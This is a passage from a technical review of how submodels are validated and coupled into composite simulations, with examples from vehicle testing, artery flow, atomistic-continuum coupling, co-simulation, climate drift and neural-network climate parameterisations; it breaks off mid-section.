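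One condition on the list is that the ball, the fluid and the Earth interact with nothing else. Joining the model to another one usually breaks this condition. Spiegel and colleagues conclude that the team must then specify the interactions between every pair of object types. Thirty types make 435 pairs, so a team will be tempted to let a blank entry mean no interaction. Spiegel and colleagues warn that this default can hide interactions left out by accident. In the district, a blank entry for the cable and the inverter's cabinet would look the same whether someone had measured the heat between them or never thought of it.

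Measurements do not determine where a region ends either. In an example from the National Research Council, researchers have timed a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. A cautious modeller would trust the model only for those three balls and the tested heights, while a bolder one would include any ball whose size and density lie between those of the tested balls. That would include the softball, although its surface may be smoother or rougher than theirs. The council wants every validation statement to name the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the domain of applicability, but it considers a rigorous definition of that domain an unsolved problem.

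### Comparing the lists by computer

Once two teams have written their lists, software can compare them. King (2009), in *On the Role of Assertions for Conceptual Modeling*, tried this on the same falling ball. He encoded the assertions behind alternative models in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of concepts and their relations. His program then flagged potential conflicts between ontologies that had already passed a consistency check.

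A program like this could help the district's builders by flagging a conflict if the household team had written "prices change once a season" and the AI system's team had written "prices change every half-hour". But it needs both entries, and King notes that many assumptions stay hidden until someone deliberately looks for them. He counted his test as a success if the program identified a potential conflict, so we can't tell from the result what share of conflicts it would find between models that strangers had built.

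### Frames that choose a model on the road

A validity frame is more structured than a list of assertions. It also records which parts of the model represent each property and how to calibrate the model. In their 2023 experience report, Biglari and Denil used validity frames to let the lane-changing car choose a prediction model during a simulated drive.

Their library held five related models of the traffic: a detailed one, two that each left out some of its properties, and an approximation of each of those two that needed less computation. A decision tree first used factors such as the turn signal ahead to narrow the choice of model. The car could then use an approximation wherever it led to the same decision as the model it approximated.

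The trial left out the hardest part of the work, since Biglari and Denil assumed that suitable frames could be built and that the models in them were already valid. They converted the frames into a decision tree by hand, which they could do because they fully understood their system. They argue that the simpler models must save computing time, but they report no timings.

They also leave open how to rank models whose frames involve several properties. A model that is valid at high speeds on dry roads is neither more nor less valid than one that works at low speeds in any weather. The designer has to decide which property the tree should test first.

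All five models represent the same traffic, so their frames never had to be combined across an interface. In a composite, switching one submodel would also change the errors passed to the submodels connected to it. For example, a household model that needs less computation but is less accurate would narrow the district's range of allowed prices, even though the inverter's and cable's frames would be unchanged.

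### Assembling a driving simulation from written domains

Braun and colleagues propose combining the regions of different models to configure a simulation semi-automatically for each of the many test cases that an automated car has to pass. A test case consists of a scenario and a criterion for judging the result. They turn each test case into a contract whose assumption *A*<sub>test</sub> describes the scenario's conditions and whose guarantee *G*<sub>test</sub> describes how accurate the simulation must be for the verdict to count. Each available model also has a contract, which describes the model's validity domain.

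A program would choose one model for each component, check that data types and units match, and compose the contracts. It would accept the set-up if the composite contract (*A*, *G*) refines the test contract:

$$A_{\text{test}}\subseteq A,\qquad G\subseteq G_{\text{test}}.$$

The composite must therefore cover every condition in the test and be at least as accurate as the test requires. If several set-ups pass, the program can choose the one that needs the least computing. If none passes, the quotient operation gives the requirements for a new model.

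The district's composite covers prices from 27.5 to 40 pence with a temperature error of at most 7.85 degrees. It would qualify for a test at 30 to 38 pence that allows an error of 8 degrees, but not for a test at 25 pence, which is below its price range, or for one that allows an error of only 5 degrees.

This matching needs a shared vocabulary. Suppose a scenario includes heavy rain, but the developers of a camera model tested it only in dry weather. The program will reject the camera model only if the model's contract mentions rain and the vocabulary links that entry to the scenario. Braun and colleagues think any vocabulary for open roads will be incomplete, so they expect the method to accept some set-ups that are not valid enough.

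As a partial remedy, they propose turning the contracts into monitors that check the variables recorded during a run and report which variable broke a condition and when. In the district, such a monitor would detect demand rising above the inverter model's 220-kilowatt limit, but it could not detect rain, because the simulation does not represent it.

The proposal has not yet been tested empirically. Braun and colleagues illustrate it with two abstract components, one of which has two candidate models, and leave its use with real models and large libraries to future work. Writing a good contract for every model and test case would be a large job, and they expect it to require training and software support.

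### Regions defined by a decision

If nobody has recorded a model's region, a team may be able to search for it. Biglari and Denil's DOTechnique compares a simple model *m*<sub>s</sub> with a detailed model *m*<sub>h</sub> and asks where both lead the decision maker *D* to the same choice. For decisions such as whether to change lanes, the region is

$$V=\{x\in F : D(m_h(x))=D(m_s(x))\},$$

where *F* contains the inputs that satisfy known constraints, such as a minimum speed of 6 metres per second.

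Biglari and Denil use binary search to find the edge of this region. They start with one distance to a neighbouring car at which the two models lead to the same decision and another at which they don't. They test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the edge, and repeat. Seven rounds locate the edge to within a metre on a 100-metre stretch. They then run the same search for the neighbour's velocity at each valid position, and for its acceleration at each valid combination of position and velocity.

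Knowledge of the physics can reduce the testing needed. In one cited example, a machine that weighs 15,220 kilograms cannot brake safely on a 19-degree slope, so there is no need to test heavier machines or steeper slopes. The lane-changing search similarly assumes that once the simple model is valid at some distance, it is valid at all greater distances, so it would miss a gap in the region farther out. The one case study has six surrounding cars, and the published algorithm varies them one at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when two cars are close to their limits together.

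Biglari and Denil do not discuss combining the regions of different models, but their definition implies that taking the overlap of the regions is not enough. Suppose the district must decide whether the current stays below 300 amperes. The detailed household and inverter models together give 280 amperes, and replacing either one with a simple version adds 12.

| Household model | Inverter model | Calculated current | Below 300 amperes? |
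|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 280 amperes | Yes |
| Simple | Detailed | 292 amperes | Yes |
| Detailed | Simple | 292 amperes | Yes |
| Simple | Simple | 304 amperes | No |

Each simple model passes the decision test here, but the two combined do not. The team could prevent this by recording the margin as well as the decision. If the margin is 20 amperes, the team could safely combine two simple models that each shift the current by less than 10 amperes. But this means setting an ordinary error tolerance, which the technique was meant to make unnecessary. Alternatively, the team could run the search on the whole composite, but it would need a detailed composite that already matches the world.

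A validity region found for one decision may also be useless for the next submodel. At 40 pence, the predicted current is 210 amperes and the real current is 255. Both are below 300 amperes, so the error does not change the decision. But if the cable model takes the predicted current as input, the temperature it calculates will be about 14 degrees too low.

### Carrying uncertainty from parts to the whole

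Engineers who validate large systems usually work up a hierarchy, testing materials first, then components, then subsystems, and finally the complete system. Tests near the top are the most relevant but usually the scarcest. Much of the research is therefore about how to use results from the lower levels.

Kapusuzoglu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model*, do this for the rotor blades of a gas turbine. Let *ψ*₁ be the unknown parameters at the lower level, *ψ*₂ those at the higher level, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ the measurements at each. If the two sets of measurements are independent, then

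$$P(\psi_1,\psi_2\mid D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;P(D_1\mid\psi_1)\,P(\psi_1)\;P(D_2\mid\psi_1,\psi_2)\,P(\psi_2).$$

The first two factors represent what the lower-level tests imply about *ψ*₁. The higher-level analysis starts from that result and uses the new measurements to adjust *ψ*₁ again and estimate *ψ*₂. A parameter that the component tests left uncertain stays uncertain at the higher level unless the system tests reduce that uncertainty.

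The second adjustment can hide an error in one part by introducing another elsewhere. Suppose the district's households use 200 kilowatts but their model predicts 180, and the real cable is 60 degrees above its surroundings. The cable formula *I*²/1500 gives only 48.6 degrees for the predicted current. Calibrating only the cable's constant would change it from 1500 to 1215, and the composite would match the measurement exactly. If someone later corrects the household model, the composite will predict 74 degrees instead of 60.

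To limit such effects, modellers can add a discrepancy term, which represents the error that remains even with the best parameter values. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues include one in their general method. *Bayesian Uncertainty Integration for Model Calibration, Validation, and Prediction* (Mullins and Mahadevan, 2016) leaves it out, partly because it may be impossible to separate its effect from that of the parameters using the data. Mullins and Mahadevan instead use the result of a validation test to widen the parameters' uncertainty.

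In one trial, researchers used a challenge problem from Sandia National Laboratories about storage tanks under pressure. They calibrated a model with measurements of materials, tank dimensions and pressurised tanks in a laboratory. Then they compared its predictions with the wall movements of four tanks in the field, which were pressurised and also held liquid. They measured reliability as the probability, *r*, that a measurement lies within a tolerance of the model's mean prediction. They set the tolerance so that about 95 percent of measurements would fall inside it if the model had the right average and natural variation. The mean reliability was about 0.4.

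They then mixed two probability distributions for the parameters *θ*:

$$p(\theta)=r\,p_{\text{calibrated}}(\theta)+(1-r)\,p_{\text{wide}}(\theta).$$

With *r* = 0.4, the calibrated values get 40 percent of the weight, and a wider distribution based on the manufacturer's data gets 60 percent. This sensibly makes a prediction more cautious after a poor test, but it can compensate for missing physics only if some value of the parameters produces a similar effect. Using a single figure also loses information about the validity region, because the model was more reliable near the ends of the tank than elsewhere. The prediction that mattered was the stress in the wall, which nobody had measured.

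A lower-level test may also be a poor guide to the full system. In *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, Li and Mahadevan represent the physics of the test and of the full system as vectors and score the test's relevance by the squared cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Another chapter of that volume considers a structure with an energy-absorbing mechanical joint. If engineers tested the joint with vibrations unlike those in the full structure, the difference adds uncertainty that the component tests cannot remove.

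Calculating a bound for the whole requires knowledge of how the parts interact. *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty* (2021) combines the uncertainty of each subsystem with a measure of how the subsystems interact, for a directed network with one final output. In the same volume as Li and Mahadevan, Worden and colleagues ask in general whether a model built by joining models of two components and their interface stays within a distance *ε* of the assembled structure, and what the smallest such *ε* is. A hierarchy of tests can help answer this for a particular structure, but only if some of the tests include the interface.

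### Scoring how well two models fit together

When there are no measurements of the whole, analysts sometimes rely on judgment. Young and Ezell (2019), in *Validation Risk in Hierarchical Models*, propose a risk score for using one model's output as another's input. Analysts break both models down into objects, processes and relationships and judge how closely these match. They then run the receiving model with and without the other and rate how much its results change. With *m* for the misalignment and *c* for the change, both between 0 and 1, the risk is

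$$R=mc\,(1-m+mc).$$

The procedure makes analysts compare assumptions that they might otherwise overlook. Young and Ezell intend poorer alignment to mean higher risk, but their formula does not always give higher risk when the change in the results is small. With a change of 0.2, a misalignment of 0.625 gives a risk of 0.0625, but complete misalignment gives only 0.04.

A large change in the results is not necessarily bad either, because the second model may be correcting a serious error in the first. Neither *m* nor *c* involves a measurement of the real system, so the score can help identify doubtful connections but cannot establish that a connection is valid.

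### Influence and validity

Industry has more formal ways to assess how far a model can be trusted. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) reviewed five of them for the French research institute IRT SystemX, with engineers from Renault, Stellantis and other companies. The five are a NASA standard, a maturity model for computer simulation, an industry white paper, the institute's own questionnaire for carmakers and suppliers, and a European regulation on automated vehicles. All five assess models one at a time, and none has a systematic method for working out how errors spread across interfaces or what new behaviour arises when models are joined.

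They also rely largely on what a model's developers report about it, which is a particular weakness when the model comes from a supplier. Suppliers often deliver models compiled to the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), an exchange format that lets them keep their know-how secret. The team that receives such a model can run it but can't look inside for conditions the supplier forgot to mention.

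Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each submodel affects the outputs that matter for a decision. Existing methods do this for parameters, but the number of model runs they need varies widely. For a composite with 50 parameters, a local analysis, which changes each parameter slightly around one operating point, needs as few as 51 runs. The Morris method repeats such changes from many starting points, and needs 1,020 runs for 20 starting points. Sobol indices divide the variation in the output among the parameters and their interactions, and computing them with 1,000 sample points takes about 52,000 runs. Some statistical methods need only one run, but they detect only linear relationships.

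None of these methods measures the influence of a submodel as a whole. Removing a submodel, as AI researchers remove parts of a neural network to see what they contribute, would leave the next one without input. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest replacing it with a simplified or degraded version. They have not yet developed this into a method, and they conclude that no existing approach is adequate for whole assemblies.

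The result of such a replacement depends on the price at which it is tested. Suppose the district's team replaces the household model with a constant demand of 180 kilowatts. At 30 pence the original model also predicts 180 kilowatts, so the calculated cable temperature stays the same and the household model appears to have no influence. At 40 pence the original model predicts 140 kilowatts, and the replacement raises the calculated temperature by 19 degrees.

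Influence is how far the composite's output moves when a submodel's output changes, while validity depends on how far the submodel's output is from the real value. Even a perfect measurement of influence would therefore not establish validity. In the error bound for a chain, the upstream model contributes *Lε*₁, where *L* measures its influence and *ε*₁ measures its error, so it does little harm if either is small enough. Measuring influence can help a team decide which submodel to test next, but the team still has to run the test to find that submodel's error.

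Estimates of influence calculated from a model can also share the model's errors. A sensitivity analysis of the district's composite would assign no influence to the temperature of the inverter's cabinet, because the composite has no variable for it.

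## Computer experiments with coupled physics models

When a composite model disagrees with measurements, the cause may be a missing variable like this one, an inaccurate submodel, or the way the submodels are joined. Computer experiments can separate these causes. If each solver handles its own equations correctly and the joined calculation still goes wrong, the coupling must be at fault. Engineers and physicists have studied several such failures in detail. Because they chose cases where something had gone wrong, their studies show how coupling can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

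### A light wall and a heavy fluid

To simulate blood flowing through an artery, a team can join a fluid solver to a solver for the elastic wall. The fluid solver needs the wall's movement, and the wall solver needs the fluid's pressure. In explicit coupling, each solver runs once per time step, using the latest result from the other. Engineers have long used this method successfully to simulate the vibrations of aircraft in flight. For arteries, however, it often produced growing, unphysical oscillations, and shortening the time step didn't help.

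Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile (2005), in *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*, explained this with a simplified model of a thin elastic tube filled with an incompressible fluid without friction. The wall can't accelerate without also accelerating some of the fluid, which therefore acts as extra mass. For one pattern of wall movement, the combined equation is

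$$(\rho_s h_s+\rho_f\mu)\,\ddot\eta+a\eta=p.$$

Here *η* is the wall's displacement, the two dots stand for acceleration, *a* is the wall's stiffness and *p* is the outside pressure. The wall has density *ρ*<sub>s</sub> and thickness *h*<sub>s</sub>, so *ρ*<sub>s</sub>*h*<sub>s</sub> is its mass per unit area. The fluid has density *ρ*<sub>f</sub>, and *μ* is the thickness of the layer of fluid that in effect moves with the wall. A long bulge moves more fluid along the tube than a short ripple, so its *μ* is larger.

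Explicit coupling splits the two masses between different time steps. The fluid solver calculates the pressure from the wall's previous acceleration, and the wall solver uses that pressure to calculate the next one. Leaving out stiffness and outside pressure,

$$\rho_s h_s\,\ddot\eta_{\text{new}}=-\rho_f\mu\,\ddot\eta_{\text{old}}.$$

If the fluid's effective mass is larger than the wall's, the acceleration changes sign and grows at every step. The length of the time step doesn't appear in this equation. Causin and colleagues proved that the full scheme is unstable at every time step if

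$$\frac{\rho_s h_s}{\rho_f\,\mu_{\max}}<1,\qquad \mu_{\max}=\frac{L}{\pi\tanh(\pi R/L)},$$

where *L* is the tube's length, *R* its radius and *μ*<sub>max</sub> the largest value of *μ*.

For a tube 6 centimetres long with a radius of 1 centimetre, *μ*<sub>max</sub> is 3.98 centimetres. Blood has a density of about 1 gram per cubic centimetre, so the wall would need a mass of at least 3.98 grams per square centimetre. An arterial wall 0.1 centimetres thick has only about 0.11 grams per square centimetre. (The paper lists 1.1 grams per square centimetre, apparently a density per cubic centimetre with the wrong unit, but that would also be too little.) At 0.11 grams per square centimetre, each step multiplies the acceleration by about 36. The minimum mass is 0.7 grams per square centimetre for a tube 2 centimetres long and 10.46 for one of 10 centimetres.

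The formula for *μ*<sub>max</sub> holds only for the tube, but a rough comparison shows why wings avoid this problem. Air near the ground has a density of about 0.0012 grams per cubic centimetre. Even if a layer of air 3 metres thick moved with the wing, it would add only 0.36 grams per square centimetre. A wing weighing 30 kilograms per square metre has 3 grams per square centimetre, about eight times as much.

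Causin and colleagues tested the limit for the 6-centimetre tube with three time steps, the longest a hundred times the shortest. Each time, the calculation became unstable close to the predicted wall mass. The results also closely matched those from an earlier simulation with the full nonlinear equations, so the simplified model seems to capture the main cause of the instability.

One remedy is implicit coupling, which repeats both solvers within each time step until their results agree. In the simplified model this is stable at any time step, but slow when the wall is light. The repetitions converge only if each one applies a small enough fraction of the computed correction. For very short time steps, this fraction must stay below 0.86 for a wall of 3 grams per square centimetre, and below about 0.05 for a wall of 0.11 grams per square centimetre.

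Banks, Henshaw and Schwendeman (2013), in *A stable partitioned FSI algorithm for incompressible flow and elastic solids*, avoid the repetitions by imposing a mixture of conditions at the interface, instead of passing motion one way and force the other as the traditional scheme does. On a model problem, their scheme is stable at any density ratio. They also found that the traditional scheme is formally unstable at any density ratio when the elastic solid is thick. According to *A stable added-mass partitioned (AMP) algorithm for elastic solids and incompressible flow* (2018), refining the grid increases the added-mass effect. Refining a grid for accuracy could therefore cause the instability.

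This failure is easy to see because the computed values soon become absurd. The fault lies only in the numerical method, since Causin and colleagues proved that the coupled equations have exactly one solution, which implicit coupling can find. For a simple tube, their formula can predict the instability before the simulation runs, but other shapes require an estimate of *μ*<sub>max</sub>.

The condition combines the wall's mass, the fluid's density and the shape of the vessel, so neither team could have found it by testing its own solver or stated it as a range for its own parameters. But the fluid team can record how much pressure a given acceleration produces, and the wall team can record how much acceleration a given pressure produces. The product of the two is the loop gain. The instability begins where the loop gain exceeds 1, so these two records are enough to calculate the limit.

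### Forces that neither model contains

In the artery example, a better numerical method gives the right answer, but when physicists join a model of individual atoms to a model of continuous material, the joined equations themselves can be wrong. Such composites are used to study cracks, for example. The position of every atom matters near the tip of a crack, but farther away a continuum model, which ignores individual atoms, is accurate enough and needs much less computation.

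The original quasicontinuum method joins an atomistic model to a continuum model by adding their energies. Under uniform strain, where the whole material stretches by the same proportion, the atomistic model, the continuum model and the composite all have exactly the same energy. Even so, the composite exerts "ghost forces" on atoms near the boundary that should stay at rest. Dobson and Luskin (2008), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*, calculated these forces for a one-dimensional chain.

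Atoms 1 to 6 are consecutive atoms in a long chain. The atomistic model covers atoms 1 to 3 and everything to their left, and the continuum model covers the rest. Each atom interacts with its nearest neighbours and with the atoms two places away. The forces between nearest neighbours cancel everywhere, which leaves only the long bonds between atoms two places apart.

When the chain is evenly stretched, each long bond pulls with the same force *T*, so these bonds pull an atom in the atomistic region with *T* from each side. The continuum model replaces the long bonds with springs between nearest neighbours. Two long bonds span every gap between neighbours, so each spring pulls with 2*T*.

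At the boundary, the method splits each bond's energy equally between its two atoms and counts only the atomistic atoms' halves. It therefore counts half the energy of the 2–4 bond and of the 3–5 bond. It also counts half the energy of the spring between atoms 3 and 4, which pulls with *T* instead of 2*T*.

| Atom | Pull to the left | Pull to the right | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | *T* | 0 |
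| 2 | *T* | ½*T* | ½*T* to the left |
| 3 | *T* | ½*T* + *T* | ½*T* to the right |
| 4 | ½*T* + *T* | 2*T* | ½*T* to the right |
| 5 | ½*T* + 2*T* | 2*T* | ½*T* to the left |
| 6 | 2*T* | 2*T* | 0 |

The four ghost forces add up to zero. They also do no net work when the whole chain stretches evenly, so comparing energies under uniform strain can't reveal them. The force on an atom depends on how the energy changes when that atom moves alone, which never happens under uniform strain.

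The patch test from structural engineering does detect them. It applies a uniform strain to the joined model and checks whether the internal forces are zero. The test needs no measurements because both submodels already give the correct answer, which is zero. The chain passes except at the four atoms around the boundary.

How much this matters depends on the composite's purpose. Dobson and Luskin proved, for small displacements of the chain, that the error in the atoms' positions shrinks in proportion to the spacing between atoms. The error in the strain at the boundary doesn't shrink, although it falls quickly with distance from the boundary. The composite could therefore be valid for calculating how far a long bar stretches but not for predicting whether a bond near the boundary breaks.

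*Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) compares several remedies. The oldest, still common at the time, is a correction for the ghost forces. The quasi-nonlocal method removes them when atoms interact over short distances but leaves some when the interactions reach farther. The force-based method drops the shared energy and takes the force on each atom from the model of that atom's region. *T* then acts on atom 3 from both sides, and 2*T* acts on atom 4 from both sides. Both atoms stay at rest, but the forces across the boundary no longer come in equal and opposite pairs.

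Later work kept a shared energy but changed how the boundary is treated. *Consistent Energy-Based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling for Two-Body Potentials in One and Two Dimensions* (2010) gives versions of this energy without ghost forces for atoms that interact in pairs. *Energy-Based Atomistic-to-Continuum Coupling Without Ghost Forces* (2013) derives conditions that boundary parameters must satisfy for the coupling to pass patch tests for both energy and force.

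Ghost forces are harder to notice than the artery's oscillations, because the calculation finishes normally and gives a plausible answer. A better solver wouldn't remove the error, since it would only find the minimum of the wrong energy more precisely. The patch test is a quick check on the equations at the boundary, but passing it shows only that the composite handles uniform strain correctly.

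### Energy errors between simulators

In co-simulation, a coordinating program joins simulators, which may be black-box models from different suppliers. It runs each simulator separately for a short interval, then passes outputs from one simulator to another as inputs. Between exchanges, a simulator gets no updates to its inputs, so it often holds them constant. Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017) surveyed five years of such work in *Co-simulation*. They wrote that how to ensure a composite keeps properties of its parts, such as accuracy or validity, was an open research question. The applications they found joined only two simulators on average.

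A mass on a spring shows what can go wrong. The following example simplifies one from Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, by leaving out the damper. One simulator represents the spring and receives the mass's velocity *v*. The other represents the mass and receives the spring's force, which is −*x* when the spring is stretched by *x*. With the mass and the spring's stiffness both set to 1, an exchange interval of Δ*t* gives

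$$x_{\text{new}}=x+v\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v-x\,\Delta t.$$

Each simulator solves its own equations exactly for the inputs it holds. The energy, ½(*x*² + *v*²), should stay constant, but the two formulas together multiply it by 1 + Δ*t*² at every exchange. In each interval, the spring receives slightly more energy than the mass gives up.

Running the simulators one after the other changes the result. If the mass simulator runs first and the spring simulator then uses the new velocity, the energy rises and falls slightly but doesn't keep growing. The table assumes that the spring starts stretched and the mass starts at rest.

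| Order of execution | Exchange interval | Energy after 10 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.1 | 2.7 times the true value |
| Both at once | 0.01 | 1.1 times the true value |
| Mass first, then spring | 0.1 | Within about 5 percent of the true value |

When both submodels run at once with an exchange interval of 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per exchange. If a real damper removed half a percent of the energy in the same time, the real mass would come to rest while the simulated mass swung more and more widely.

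Gomes and colleagues give an example with two masses joined by springs and dampers, again with exact simulators. They calculate a growth factor for each exchange, and the co-simulation is stable if this factor is below 1. With an interval of 0.001 between exchanges, the factor is 0.9992. When they raise a damping constant to 6 million, the factor rises to about 76, although a real damper only removes energy.

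The survey recommends repeating each interval until the simulators' results agree, as in implicit coupling. But this requires simulators that can return to an earlier state, which many commercial ones can't do, and it can take too long for industrial use. When simulators run in sequence without repetition, putting them in a good order, for example with the heaviest mass first, helps a little. A team that can't look inside the simulators may not know which order is good.

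Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations*, developed a test of the coupling that doesn't require looking inside the simulators. It works if the two exchanged quantities multiply to give power, as force and velocity or voltage and current do. The coordinating program compares the power that one simulator sends with the power that the other receives. Any difference means the coupling has created or destroyed energy. In simulations of a car's suspension, they used this difference to adjust how often the simulators exchanged data, which reduced errors by up to 93 percent without extra computation.

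Sadjina and colleagues consider balanced energy a strong indication of valid results, but a simulator with the wrong spring stiffness can still balance its energy perfectly. Many interfaces in a world model also have no equivalent test. In the district, price times demand gives a flow of money, which no law of physics requires the household model to conserve.

Shorter intervals usually reduce these errors, but Kyllingstad found a case where shortening the interval during a simulation can introduce one. Suppose two reservoirs exchange water through a pipe, and each simulator separately records how much water has passed. One simulator holds the flow constant between exchanges, so the records differ slightly. Changing the interval from Δ*t* to Δ*t*′ while the flow is *q* adds about ½*q*(Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*) to the difference. At a flow of 2 litres per second, shortening the interval from 0.1 to 0.01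 seconds changes the difference by about 0.09 litres.

Later changes may cancel this discrepancy, but if the flow has stopped by then, it remains and the total volume of water is wrong. In Kyllingstad's simulations, a program that adjusted the interval automatically sometimes ended with a larger discrepancy than one that kept it at its longest setting. The automatic program did better when the mass on a spring had a different starting velocity. Kyllingstad suggests limiting changes to the interval while flows are large.

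The order of execution can determine whether a calculation works. *A Comparison of Multirate Co-Simulation Techniques for Field-Circuit Coupled Problems* (Wiesheu, Schöps and Cortes Garcia, 2026) joins models of magnetic fields to models of electrical circuits. It tests an inductor and a transformer with three choices of which quantities the models exchange and two standard methods for advancing time, and compares the results with an accurate solution of the whole system.

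For the transformer, the trapezoidal rule failed with all three choices of exchanged quantities when the circuit ran first, but worked with two of them when the field ran first. Wiesheu and colleagues suspect that running the circuit first gives the circuit starting values that contradict the field's. The implicit Euler method, which is normally less accurate, converged in every case, although one choice needed extremely small time steps. The best method for a submodel alone may therefore work poorly in a composite.

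In these examples the equations are sound, and the errors come from how the simulators exchange values. Some failures are obvious, but a slow gain in energy or a few missing litres can look like ordinary behaviour. Besides checking energy and volume, a team can repeat the run with values exchanged at a different interval or in a different order. If the results change noticeably, at least one of the runs is inaccurate.

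### Climate models that drifted

Climate scientists build and tune models of the atmosphere and the ocean separately. They test the atmosphere model with observed sea temperatures and the ocean model with observed atmospheric conditions. Early coupled models often drifted into an unrealistic climate, although both parts had passed careful tests.

Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1987), in *A Flux Correction Method for Removing the Climate Drift*, reproduced the problem with only two temperatures, one for the atmosphere and one for the ocean. The correct values were 286 and 288 kelvin. They then introduced small errors by setting the two submodels' rates of heat loss to space about 1 and 2 percent too low.

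| | Error in the atmosphere | Error in the ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Tested separately | 0.12 degrees | 0.20 degrees |
| Joined | 9.57 degrees | 9.94 degrees |
| Joined, with flux correction | 0.12 degrees | 0.20 degrees |

In the separate tests, the observed temperature limits each submodel's error. If the modelled atmosphere gets too warm, it loses heat to an ocean that stays at 288 kelvin. In the composite, the ocean also warms and returns some of that heat. An error of one degree in either submodel causes an error of more than 0.95 degrees in the other, so the loop gain is about 0.92. By the formula for errors in a feedback loop, errors of 0.12 and 0.20 degrees then grow to almost 4 degrees in each submodel.

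The remaining warming, about 6 degrees, comes from the loss of sea ice. In this model the ice starts to disappear when the ocean reaches 290 kelvin, and the darker water it exposes absorbs more sunlight. The ocean model never came near that temperature in its separate test, but in the composite the first 4 degrees of warming take it past 290 kelvin.

Sausen and colleagues proposed adding a constant correction, later called a flux adjustment, to the heat that each submodel receives at the interface. In the example, the correction removes 2.01 watts per square metre from the atmosphere and 1.22 from the ocean. This eliminates the drift but violates the conservation of energy, because the removed heat disappears from the composite.

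The experiments also tested how the composites respond to change, by reducing the atmosphere's heat loss by a further 2 percent. The atmosphere warmed by 9.08 degrees in the correct model and 9.18 degrees in the corrected composite, but by only 3.53 degrees in the uncorrected composite, because its ice had already gone. Another remedy, constantly pulling both temperatures back towards the observed values, also stopped the drift but allowed only 0.17 degrees of warming. A composite that closely matches today's climate can therefore still be useless for predicting a change.

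The flux correction worked in this example, but the two submodels had the right structure and only slightly wrong coefficients. A constant correction can't repair a submodel that responds wrongly to change. It also hides drift, which Sausen and colleagues themselves called "an extremely sensitive indicator of model imperfections".

Most global climate models no longer use flux adjustments, because their submodels have improved enough to stay close to a realistic climate without them. Smaller drifts remain, some from starting a simulation before the deep ocean has settled and others from heat or water that the composite fails to conserve. In most recent models, the drift in the ocean's heat content is small, but not negligible compared with the warming of recent decades.

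Some forecasting research also still uses flux adjustments. In *Flux Adjustment on Seasonal-Scale Sea Surface Temperature Drift in NICOCO*, Masunaga, Miyakawa and colleagues (2023) tested a simple adjustment in a high-resolution model for forecasts of weeks to months. They describe drift over a season as inevitable in such models because the components are out of balance.

The drift comes from small errors in the submodels' equations that looked harmless when each submodel was tested separately. The numerical method caused the artery's oscillations, but it doesn't cause the drift, since an exact solution of the two-temperature model drifts too. The standard check for drift is a control run, a long simulation in which outside influences such as greenhouse gases stay constant. Any lasting trend in this run is drift, and researchers often subtract it from their other simulations, though this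 leaves the underlying errors in the model.

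## Learned submodels that pass alone and fail when coupled

The submodels in those climate experiments were equations written by people. Researchers are now trying to replace some of these equations with neural networks trained to imitate recorded examples. Climate modelling offers good evidence on how such learned submodels behave in a composite, because researchers often test the same network both alone and coupled.

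A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. A submodel called a parameterisation estimates how the clouds in each column heat and moisten the air. Simulations with a grid of a few kilometres can represent large storms directly, but they need too much computing for long climate runs. A team can run one for a short time, record the state of every column and the heating and moistening that followed, and train a network to predict that heating and moistening from the state. An offline test compares the network's predictions with recordings not used in training. In an online test, the network replaces the parameterisation in the running climate model.

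### How coupling moves the inputs

Ohm's law keeps the same form at untested voltages, and physics gives some reason to trust it slightly beyond the tested range. Training only fits a network to its examples, so almost nothing constrains its output far from them. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* that the usual networks can predict unlimited heating and moistening once their inputs leave the range of the training data.

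Coupling can push the inputs out of that range. Leaving out the neighbouring columns, one time step of the coupled model is

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+g(x_n)+f(x_n).$$

Here *x*<sub>n</sub> is the state of a column, *g* is the change caused by the rest of the climate model, and *f* is the change the network predicts. In an offline test, every *x*<sub>n</sub> comes from the recording, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next step, but in an online test *x*<sub>n</sub> includes the effects of all the network's earlier errors.

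These errors can add up over many steps. *ClimSim-Online* (2023), a public dataset and test system for such networks, uses 26,280 steps per simulated year. If a network made the air 0.01 degrees too warm at every step and nothing counteracted this, the error would reach 10 degrees in two weeks.

The earlier bound for errors in a loop assumes that each submodel's own error stays below a fixed *ε*. An offline test supports this assumption only for states like the recorded ones. Once accumulated errors move a column away from those states, the network's next errors may be larger and move it further away.

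### The first coupled networks

*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) presented an early network of this kind. It ran for several simulated years when coupled to a model of an ocean-covered planet. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues compared it with a second network of identical design, trained on data from a simulation with 32 small cloud columns in each large column instead of 8. The second network's builders had tuned it less intensively, and every coupled run that used it crashed within about two weeks.

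Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, traced another crash to a misleading correlation. Heavy rain and a humid upper atmosphere occur together, probably because storms carry moisture upwards, and their network used the humidity to predict the rain. This works on recorded data, where the correlation holds, but in a coupled run an error in the humidity can produce rain that shouldn't fall. After they removed humidity and temperature in the upper atmosphere from the inputs, the coupled model ran indefinitely, although its climate still drifted.

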